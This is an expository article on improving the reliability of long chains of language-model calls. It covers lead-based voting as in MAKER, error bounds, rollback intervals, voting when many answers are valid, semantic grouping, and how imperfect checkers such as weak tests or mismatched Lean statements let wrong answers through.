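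Short steps also make voting practical. MAKER counts two answers as votes for the same candidate only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. With a 1% error rate per step, a call covering 1,000 steps would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. The expected cost in Meyerson and colleagues' formula therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

Splitting a task across calls risks losing information between them. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that if each handoff has a loss of h, a chain of L steps succeeds with probability at most e^(−(L−1)h), however good the voting is. With a loss of one in 100,000, the 20-disk task would succeed at most about once in 36,000 attempts. MAKER keeps this loss close to zero by passing on the complete position instead of a summary.

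### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

At each step, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival, which Meyerson and colleagues treat as the worst case because scattered wrong votes do less harm. The right answer's lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k.

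This is the gambler's ruin problem. In the version given in *Absorption time and absorption probabilities for a family of multidimensional gambler models* (2018), two players flip a possibly biased coin for a dollar at a time until one of them is bankrupt. A short argument gives the chance of winning. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence in which the rival wins. The original sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This factor is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio of the right answer's total chance of winning to its chance of losing. It follows that

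probability that the right answer wins = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The same factor explains why it is sensible to track the size of the lead. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, an experimenter collects data until the data favour one hypothesis over another by a chosen factor. Here that factor depends only on the lead, so a score of 14 to 10 is as strong as 4 to 0. Stopping at a set lead also saves samples on easy steps. At 1% error per vote, reaching a lead of four takes 4.1 votes on average, and the winning answer is wrong about once in 96 million steps. A majority vote of fixed size needs nine samples to get close to that error rate.

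### Why k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps

Write r for (1 − p)/p, the odds that a vote is wrong. If all s steps have the same p and their votes are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 + r^k)^(−s). When r^k is small, this is close to exp(−s·r^k), where s·r^k is roughly the expected number of wrong decisions. To succeed with probability t, the system needs s·r^k to be at most ln(1/t), which means

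k ≥ ln(s/ln(1/t))/ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required lead, k votes, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, raising the lead by one vote makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so a task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, where p is the chance that a vote is correct, so the total number of model calls grows in proportion to s·ln(s).

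The formula gives these chances of completing all 1,048,575 steps:

| Error per vote | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | about 0 | 34% | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.03% | 65% | 98% |

With a 1% error rate per vote and k = 3, the expected number of wrong decisions is 1.08, and the chance of none is about e^(−1.08), or 34%. Raising k to 4 cuts the expected number to 0.011. These probabilities are over the model's random draws, and they depend on the votes being independent and every step having the same p, above one half.

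### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on randomly sampled steps. This was cheap because the strategy determines the right answer to every step in advance. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success.

In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. This is only weak evidence that errors were independent. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, the first run would have made around ten errors. If the second run had a 25% chance of repeating each of them, there would still be about a 6% chance that it repeated none.

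MAKER discarded malformed answers and those longer than 750 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that both were signs of confused reasoning, and found that the error rate rose to around 10% once answers passed about 700 tokens. Discarding an answer turns a possible error into a missing vote, which the system can replace by sampling again. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) build a theory of agent networks in which every failure is a missing answer, but they note that the theory doesn't cover confident wrong answers or correlated failures.

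The full run got every move right. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. But errors were spread unevenly across steps. Meyerson and colleagues expected that, if errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole task. They found many more such double errors when they accepted long answers and repaired malformed ones. Discarding these answers removed some of the double errors, but not all.

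Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds. If every vote had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the probability that any of the million steps would still be undecided after 15 votes would be less than one in 100 billion. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for this step, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto that peg. It then wrote the new position in two different ways, so MAKER counted the two versions as separate candidates. Both broke the rules by placing a larger disk on top of a smaller one. MAKER's parser confirmed that each disk appeared exactly once but did not check the order of the disks. A simple check of the order would have rejected both answers.

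A single successful run is weak evidence of the success rate, since a system that succeeds only 5% of the time would produce one in every 20 attempts on average. The vote counts are better evidence because they show how far the right answer led at each step.

### What Meyerson and colleagues supplied in advance

Every prompt gave the model a strategy for solving the puzzle, so it did not have to work one out. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. Meyerson and colleagues also decided what counted as a step and what information to pass on. Each step had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by checking which answers matched exactly.

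They acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model could carry out instructions reliably over a very long task, separately from whether it could devise a plan. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, also describes a model following steps from a published algorithm. The model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls, with a three-sample majority vote on each arithmetic operation.

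In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let gpt-4.1-mini choose how to split up multiplication problems, and used voting to select both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is some evidence that a model can break a problem into steps itself, though only for a task with exact answers.

### The least number of samples that voting needs

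Voting must make errors very rare at every step of a long chain because the system has no way to detect when it has gone wrong. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove how many samples this requires. Let n be the number of steps and δ the acceptable chance that the whole chain fails. If each step may fail with probability δ/n, the previous section's bound for a plurality vote becomes 2·ln(An/δ)/γ² samples per step, where γ is the right answer's lead in probability over its most likely rival and A is the number of possible wrong answers.

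Zhao and colleagues then show that no method of using the samples can remove the logarithm in general. They construct a tree of two-way choices in which a hidden coin flip decides the right branch at each fork. Each model call returns the right branch with probability 1/2 + γ/2. After a wrong turn, the calls behave exactly as before, so nothing later reveals the mistake.

Choosing a branch is then the same problem as telling apart two coins, one with a probability of heads of 1/2 + γ/2 and the other with 1/2 − γ/2. With a samples on average, the chance of choosing wrongly is at least exp(−3γ²a)/4. For the chain to succeed with probability 1 − δ, these chances must add up to no more than 2δ. The most economical way to achieve this is to spread the samples evenly over the steps. After an allowance for runs that have already gone wrong, the expected total is at least

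(n/(4γ²))·ln(n/(8δ)),

for γ up to 1/2 and δ up to 1/4.

MAKER's rule comes fairly close to this limit. Suppose each sample is right 75% of the time, so γ is 1/2, and the target is a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk task. The lower bound is 14.8 samples per step. MAKER's rule needs a lead of k = 16, which takes about 32 samples per step on average. A better rule could therefore save at most slightly more than half of the samples.

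The bound applies to systems that sample only at the current step, get no feedback on whether an answer is right, and never revisit earlier steps. If each call is right 75% of the time and an exact checker is available, retrying each step until an answer passes takes 1.33 calls and 1.33 checks per step on average, however long the chain is. Zhao and colleagues also derive the error rate for checkers that sometimes make mistakes.

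### How often to check and roll back

If checking every step takes too much computation, a system can check every d steps and, when a check fails, return to the last position that passed. Going back matters because errors spread. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in agent runs of 20 to 200 steps, a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never noticed its first mistake.

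Suppose each step fails independently with probability ε, and an exact check costs as much as c model calls. A segment of d steps passes with probability (1 − ε)^d, so it takes (1 − ε)^(−d) attempts on average, each costing d + c. For a chain of n steps, the expected cost is

T(d) = (n/d)·(d + c)·(1 − ε)^(−d).

Checking often costs more in checks, while checking rarely wastes more work when a segment fails. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval,

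d = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c)/2, where β = −ln(1 − ε).

When errors are rare and checks don't take too much compute, the best number of steps between checks is close to √(c/ε), where c is the compute for one check relative to one step and ε is the error rate per step. If errors become four times rarer, the best interval roughly doubles. This rule assumes that a check takes the same compute for a segment of any length. If the compute is instead proportional to the number of steps in the segment, checking after every step uses the least compute.

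Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each chain had 16 steps, and at each step the model had to multiply a number by one constant, add another, and keep the last 16 digits. From separate calibration data, they estimated an error rate of 4.9% per step and 0.874 model calls per check. With these values, the formula gives a best interval of 3.8 steps. They fixed the interval at four before testing and ran 100 new chains. One chain failed, and the chains used an average of 25.2 model calls, exactly as forecast.

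This success depended on a shortcut that few tasks offer. Four multiply-and-add steps can be combined into one. A program computed the constants for the combined step, so the check had to cover only one calculation. Zhao and colleagues did not count the program's work when they measured the resources used.

### Steps of unequal difficulty

Zhao and colleagues forecast that GPT-6 Astra, without voting or checks, would complete a 16-step chain with probability 0.951^16, or 0.448. It completed 51 of 100 chains, close enough to the forecast for chance to explain the difference. But when they sampled the same steps repeatedly, error rates varied too much between positions for a single independent error rate to describe the results.

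These findings are compatible. In a single pass, the model answers each step once, so if the difficult positions turn up at random, the chance of completing the chain depends only on the average error rate. The gain from voting also depends on how the errors are spread, as it did for the steady and split models in the first section. Suppose two models both err on 4.9% of steps:

- **Even errors.** Every step has a 4.9% error rate. Leading by three votes raises the success rate on 16-step chains from 45% to 99.8%.
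- **Concentrated errors.** One step in ten has a 49% error rate and the rest have none. The same voting rule raises the success rate only from 45% to 46%.

GPT-6 Astra was less uneven than the second model. A 15-sample vote got all 96 steps right across six chains. But that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per step, and a million-step chain requires a rate no higher than about one in 20 million.

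If steps have different error rates, MAKER's formula needs a separate r for each one. The chance of success is then the product of 1/(1 + rᵢ^k) over all steps, and a few hard steps can largely determine it. If every step of the 20-disk task has an error rate of 0.1%, k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of success. If ten of those steps instead have an error rate of 40%, the chance falls to about 7%. Those ten steps hardly change the average error rate, and a calibration sample of 10,000 steps would miss all of them about 91% of the time. Raising k to 13 would raise the chance to 95%, but would take more than four times as many votes. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at even one step, a larger k makes failure more likely.

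A bound for the whole chain therefore needs a bound at every position that a correct run can reach. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this condition and notes that an average over separately chosen inputs may not hold for the inputs that earlier steps produce. The requirements for checking and rolling back are less strict. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the checker is exact and the chance of a new error always stays between two limits, regardless of what happened earlier, the expected amount of computation also stays between two limits, even if errors are not independent.

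Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting fails on some steps of a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two blocks of n coloured checkers by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, made a separate call for each move, and applied MAKER's voting rule with k = 3. The model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, in 16% with n = 12, and in none with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. It often left one checker out of a long row of identical ones. This mistake is less likely in the Towers of Hanoi, where the disks are numbered.

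To give the model back some context, Pushkin and Abbé have it predict the next eight moves instead of one when votes on a step disagree. The model predicts from both the current position and the one before, and the system takes a vote on the overlapping predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76% but used nearly five times as many tokens. Because different models did poorly on largely different steps, they suggest that combining models might also help.

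Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also make a chain look less reliable than it is. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. When the tasks were given separately, gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of them, which would imply a 35% success rate on a 20-task chain if failures were independent. Its actual success rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate checks when the tasks form a chain.

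## What can be voted on when many different answers are right?

A majority vote can fail even when most samples are right. Suppose a prompt has 90 valid answers with a probability of 1% each and one wrong answer with a probability of 10%. A single sample is valid 90% of the time, but the wrong answer is ten times as likely as any one valid answer, so a large enough vote will almost always pick it. The tighter of the two convergence bounds for short answers guarantees that with 195 samples, the wrong answer wins at least 99% of the time. A small vote usually ends in a tie, because three samples give three different answers about 95% of the time.

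Voting can fail here even though the samples are independent and the sampler works as intended. Hoeffding's inequality shows that most runs will be right, but a vote counts identical answers. A majority of right runs is a majority for one answer only if every right run gives the same answer.

### How classical theory copes

Computer scientists call a task with a set of valid outputs a search problem. One example is finding a 300-digit prime. There are about 10²⁹⁷ of them, so two runs of a random search will practically never return the same one.

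The usual solution is to test each candidate for validity. The program draws random odd 300-digit numbers until one passes a primality test. About one in 345 of these numbers is prime, so this takes about 345 draws on average. It doesn't matter that another run would find a different prime. *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 2012) describes a general class of search problems where this works, in which an algorithm finds a valid solution at least two-thirds of the time and an efficient procedure can recognize one.

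Another solution is to design the algorithm so that it nearly always returns the same valid answer. *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications* (Gat and Goldwasser, 2011) introduced these algorithms, now called pseudodeterministic. For each input x, the algorithm returns one particular valid answer s(x), the canonical solution, with probability at least 2/3. Two people who run the algorithm separately will usually get the same result, which helps if they need to agree on the settings of a cryptographic system. Voting also works again, because one valid answer has a majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 83 runs has an error below 1%.

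Such algorithms can be hard to find. For primes, an obvious canonical choice is the smallest prime of the required length, but searching upwards for it is guaranteed to be fast only if the first prime is never far from the start of the range. Gat and Goldwasser left open whether any efficient algorithm could return a canonical prime. In *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) found one that works for infinitely many lengths, though not necessarily all.

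For some search problems, no pseudodeterministic algorithm exists. In an example from Goldreich and colleagues, the input x has n bits, and a valid output is any string of 2n bits that no program of 2n − 7 bits or fewer can print. A random string is valid about 99% of the time, because there are too few short programs to print many of the strings. Suppose an algorithm returned the same string y more than half the time. A second program could run that algorithm with every possible sequence of coin flips and print the most common result, y. With x included, this program is only a fixed number of bits longer than n, so for large n it is short enough to make y invalid. Testing for validity is also impossible, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a short program prints a given string. An algorithm can therefore be right about 99% of the time on every input even though neither voting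 nor testing is available.

Setting a language model's temperature to zero does not make it pseudodeterministic, because a canonical solution has to be valid as well as repeatable.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Different texts can express the same answer, so one alternative to exact matching is to group the samples by meaning and vote on the groups. This usually relies on an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, and it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

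In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) has a model write five clarified versions of each question and samples ten answers to each version. Azizi groups the first of the 50 answers with every answer whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, then repeats this with the remaining answers, starting from the first, until every answer has a group.

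The order of the answers can change the groups, and therefore the winner, because similarity is not transitive. A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. Suppose the 50 answers are 20 copies of A, 12 of B and 18 of C, where B is similar to both A and C but A and C are not similar. If an A comes first, the Bs join its group, which wins 32 to 18. If a C comes first, the Bs join its group instead, and that group wins 30 to 20. If a B comes first, all 50 answers form one group.

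A method in *HEDGE* (2025) avoids this by linking similar answers and grouping all answers connected by a chain of links. The order no longer matters, but A and C always end up in the same group.

Azizi uses the groups to build a set of candidate answers, ranked by group size, instead of choosing one winner. Azizi aimed for 90% of these sets to contain the reference answer, but the average across 30 combinations of model and dataset was 65%. It was 74% on questions that a classifier had picked out in advance as likely to succeed. Whichever groups are chosen, the set cannot include an answer that the model never gave. Azizi uses "matchability" for the share of questions where some group matches the reference answer.

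In six of the 18 main combinations, one of the tested methods kept only the largest group for every question, as a vote would. That group matched the reference answer on 18% to 71% of questions, at most 5.3 percentage points below the rate for all groups together. On these short factual questions, the vote rarely discarded a right answer, and most of its errors came on questions where the model had not produced one.

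Longer answers are harder to group. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. A general-purpose encoder gave the original and altered versions an average similarity of 0.91, well above a threshold of 0.7. Models that test whether one text implies another made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France.

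Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to separate right answers from wrong ones by reading each answer together with its question. Using it in existing methods for detecting unreliable answers improved them in 120 of 126 tests. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for many requests.

Even perfect grouping by meaning would not help when the right answers differ in meaning. Azizi gives the example of South Africa's capital, which has three valid answers because the branches of government sit in different cities. If a model names each of the three 24% of the time and Johannesburg 28% of the time, it is right in 72% of samples, yet Johannesburg wins the vote. A more specific question, such as where parliament sits, would have a single right answer. A request for a condolence letter can't be narrowed to one right answer in this way,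 because many quite different letters would do.

### Choosing the most central sample

The other substitute for exact matching is to choose the sample that is closest to most of the others. *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Hsu and Sabato, 2013) proves a guarantee for this method for any metric. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

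For each sample, find the smallest radius that takes in more than half of all the samples, including itself. This is roughly its median distance to the others. Choose the sample with the smallest radius and call it c. If more than half of the samples lie within r of some good answer g, then c lies within 3r of g. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let v be any sample within r of g. Every other sample within r of g is at most 2r from v, going by way of g. More than half of the samples are therefore within 2r of v, so v's radius is at most 2r.
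2. The chosen sample c has the smallest radius of all, so more than half of the samples are within 2r of c.
3. Two sets that each contain more than half of the samples must share at least one. That shared sample is within r of g and within 2r of c, so c is within 3r of g.

The good answer g does not have to be among the samples. If each independent sample has at least a two-thirds chance of landing within r of g, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/18) for k samples, so 83 samples are again enough for 99%. In the opening example, if all 90 valid answers lie within r of some good answer and the wrong one is more than 3r from it, the wrong answer can't be chosen whenever more than half of the samples are valid.

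The guarantee can be useful for numerical estimates. If a temperature estimate can be off by three degrees, it is enough for most of the samples to be within one degree of the true value. For prose, a small distance may not mean a small difference in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that more funding "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original sentence. Negating the sentence gives 0.98, so the encoder places the opposite claim closer than a harmless rewording.

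The theorem guarantees little even when we convert these similarities into angles, which do form a metric. The rewording is 16 degrees away and the negation 11, so any r large enough to allow the rewording also allows the negation. The guarantee extends to three times that r, or 49 degrees, a similarity of 0.66. Hoche and colleagues' altered facts, at an average similarity of 0.91, would be only about 24 degrees away, though they used a different encoder.

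Another metric, the number of changed words, has the same flaw. "The contract is binding" is one change away from "The contract is not binding" but four changes away from "The agreement has legal force." Better encoders may narrow the problem, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains them on examples of negation for this purpose. But the theorem would give a guarantee about prose only if someone showed that every text within 3r of a good answer is acceptable.

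### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Voting, grouping and choosing a central sample are all forms of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method long used in machine translation. It uses a loss, a number for how bad it would be to return one text when another was wanted. The program averages each candidate's loss against all the samples and returns the candidate with the lowest average. If the loss is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, this is a plurality vote. If the loss is 0 within a group and 1 between groups, it is a vote on groups. If the loss is a distance, the method chooses the sample with the smallest average distance to the others.

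*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the method's shortfall from the best possible average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n samples, so four times as many samples would halve it. The bound applies only to the chosen score. If adding "not" to an answer barely changes its score, more samples won't correct this.

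Choosing the answer with the smallest average distance to the samples can also produce a bad compromise. Suppose 45% of samples would steer a robot one metre to the left of an obstacle, 45% one metre to the right, and 10% straight ahead. The average distance to the samples is 0.1 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1 metre from "left" or "right", but only 0.9 metres from "straight ahead". The method therefore steers the robot into the obstacle, although 90% of the samples would have avoided it.

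In recent tests, these methods helped much more with mathematics than with prose. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Dadamy and Elafifi, 2026) grouped up to 64 samples by meaning and returned the most central answer in the largest group. For mathematics, it grouped only the final answers and returned the most common one. On 200 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 59% to 67.5%. On 120 open-ended prompts, the largest average gain among three small models was 0.30 points on a judge's ten-point scale.

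The main reason is that the samples hardly differed. On a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of Qwen's answers fell into one group, and choosing the most central sample without any grouping did just as well. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 produced more variety but lowered the average score of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17. Some of the apparent agreement may come from the encoder because, as Dadamy and Elafifi acknowledge, answers that share a template but differ in substance can count as one group.

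Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, found a similar pattern with models of about 8 billion parameters and up to 256 samples. Choosing the sample nearest the centre of the largest group, rather than a random sample, improved results by up to 17 percentage points in mathematics and up to 4 in programming. For news summaries, the gain was about one point on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Larger models tended to gain less.

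### Which outputs are the same, and which are acceptable

Bounding the error of a vote requires two definitions, both fixed before sampling starts. The first determines which outputs count as the same. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out that this sameness relation has to be symmetric and transitive. It also can't depend on the order of the samples. The convergence bound for short answers then applies to groups of outputs that count as the same, and the vote converges on the most likely group.

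The second definition determines which outputs are acceptable, because the most likely group may be wrong. What counts as acceptable depends partly on values. Dadamy and Elafifi warn that where reasonable people disagree, choosing the largest group discards minority views without telling the user. The two definitions must also be compatible, so that no group contains both acceptable and unacceptable texts. Otherwise, the system could return an unacceptable text from the winning group.

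The simplest definition of sameness that meets this condition sorts answers into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable. In the opening example, the acceptable group would win with 90% of the probability. But anyone who can sort answers this way can skip the vote and return the first acceptable answer, which takes 1.1 samples on average. Voting is useful when it is easier to tell whether two answers are the same than whether either is right, as with the final number in a long calculation. Deciding whether two drafts of a letter say the same thing can be as hard as deciding whether either is good enough to send.

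## What does a checker add, and what does an imperfect one cost?

A system with a checker can return the first answer the checker accepts instead of the most common one. If the checker is exact, retrying until an answer passes is the Las Vegas algorithm from the first section, which is never wrong and takes 1/p attempts on average if each attempt succeeds with probability p. An imperfect checker lets through some wrong answers, and making more attempts does not reduce their share of the answers returned.

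### Sampling until an exact checker accepts

A model that is right 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average, and 13 attempts give it a 99% chance of success. A model that is right 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, and 459 for the same 99% chance. Voting would fail in both cases if some wrong answer were more common than the right one, but an exact checker needs only one right answer to appear. A practical system stops after m attempts, and the probability that it has nothing to return is (1 − p)^m.

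Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many attempts a set of prompts will take. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on half of all prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest. A single answer is right about 25% of the time, which would mean about four attempts per prompt if all prompts were equally hard. The actual average is 501, because the easy prompts take an average of 2 attempts and the hard ones take an average of 1,000.

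In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system then available fixed 43% with one attempt. But none of the eight Pythia models they tested solved any competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

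Coverage usually rose smoothly but slowly. If a prompt's success probability is q, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − q)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over prompts shrinks more slowly because the hardest prompts remain unsolved. If q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be 1/(k + 1), so cutting the unsolved share to a tenth would always take about ten times as many samples. Brown and colleagues found that a similar power law fitted most of their results.

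Coverage is useful only if the system can tell which sample is right. On 128 mathematics problems with numerical answers, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased the coverage of Llama-3-8B from 82.9% to 98.4%. Without a checker, Brown and colleagues chose answers by majority vote or with a reward model, which scores each answer. With the same increase in samples, the accuracy of the best of these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

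### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics comes closest to having an exact checker. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. One of Brown and colleagues' tests used 130 problems already stated in Lean, so a model could propose any text as a proof and Lean would reject all but a valid proof of the given statement.

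In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts included some Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones had none. This is only weak evidence that Lean code prevents such errors, because one mistake caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

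A proof checker certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem people care about. The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such primes. Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion if the formal statement's assumptions contradict each other, even when the contradiction is harder to spot. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

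In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Xena also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let the checker accept a proof of something false. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI, and notes that for many of OpenAI's results nobody had yet run them systematically.

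The guarantee for retrying is strongest when a person fixes and checks the formal statement before the model searches for a proof. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, and retries until Lean accepts, the loop can stop at a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean is then an imperfect checker of the intended theorem, even if every proof it accepts is valid.

### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

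Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. On each attempt, the model gives a right answer that passes with probability a = ps and a wrong answer that passes with probability b = (1 − p)f. Otherwise, the system tries again. The probability that the first accepted answer comes on attempt t and is wrong is (1 − a − b)^(t−1)·b. Summing over all t gives

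share of accepted answers that are wrong = b/(a + b) = (1 − p)f/(ps + (1 − p)f).

The result does not depend on the number of attempts. After each rejection the system starts again from the same state, so an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. The table shows the share for a checker that accepts every right answer (s = 1).

| Model's accuracy on the prompt | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
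|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 31% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% | 9% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same checker can therefore be adequate for one model and nearly useless for another. Suppose a checker passes 5% of wrong answers. A model that is right 1% of the time produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, and about five of those 99 pass. To keep wrong answers to 1% of those accepted from this model, the checker could pass only about one wrong answer in 10,000.

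Imperfect checking can also make a weak model look efficient. The loop takes 1/(a + b) attempts on average, so the model that is right 1% of the time takes 17 attempts with the 5% checker and 100 with an exact one. The loop ends sooner because it usually ends on a wrong answer. If the model never gets a prompt right, the loop would run forever with an exact checker, but with the 5% checker it would return a wrong answer after 20 attempts on average.

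A checker that rejects some right answers requires more attempts. If it also accepts some wrong ones, rejecting right answers raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because the odds that an accepted answer is wrong equal the odds before checking multiplied by f/s. If the 5% checker also rejected half of all right answers, that share would rise from 10.4% to 18.9% for the 30% model.

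Zhao and colleagues, whose check-and-rollback rule applies to long chains of steps, prove this formula for a single step and extend it to a whole chain. For example, if each accepted step has a 10.4% chance of being wrong, a 16-step chain is entirely right only about 17% of the time.

### Why more attempts can make results worse

The formula holds for one prompt at a time. Across a mix of prompts, more attempts do increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The split model, for example, is always right on 90% of prompts and never right on the rest. With the 5% checker and one attempt per prompt, 0.6% of its accepted answers are wrong. The share rises to 4.3% with up to ten attempts and to 10% with no limit, because the system answers the easy prompts on the first attempt and all later attempts go to prompts where only a wrong answer can pass.

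Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They sampled at least 200 solutions per problem on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and accepted those that passed its original tests. They then graded the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. One problem is to return the positive numbers in a list. A solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

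Weaker models had a higher share of wrong solutions among those that passed. Even with unlimited resampling, a weak model cannot match a single attempt by a strong one if the strong model's accuracy is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted answers that are right. In the table above, the model that is right 30% of the time reaches 89.6% with the 5% checker and unlimited attempts, so it never quite matches one attempt by a model that is right 90% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found that several real models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they were sampled.

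They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if returning a wrong solution does harm. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if sampling was free. The formula helps explain why the limits are so low. Another attempt at a prompt is worthwhile only if ps is greater than c(1 − p)f, where c is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. For the 5% checker and c = 4, p must be greater than one-sixth. After several rejections, most of the remaining prompts have a lower p than that.

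These measurements come from old models and tests with known gaps, and a few problems with poor tests caused most of the effect, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems. But the ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes passes wrong answers. The ceiling also matters for Brown and colleagues' code results, because they used the same tests to pick solutions and to grade them. Their method counted a wrong solution that passed the tests as a success, so it could not detect this kind of error.

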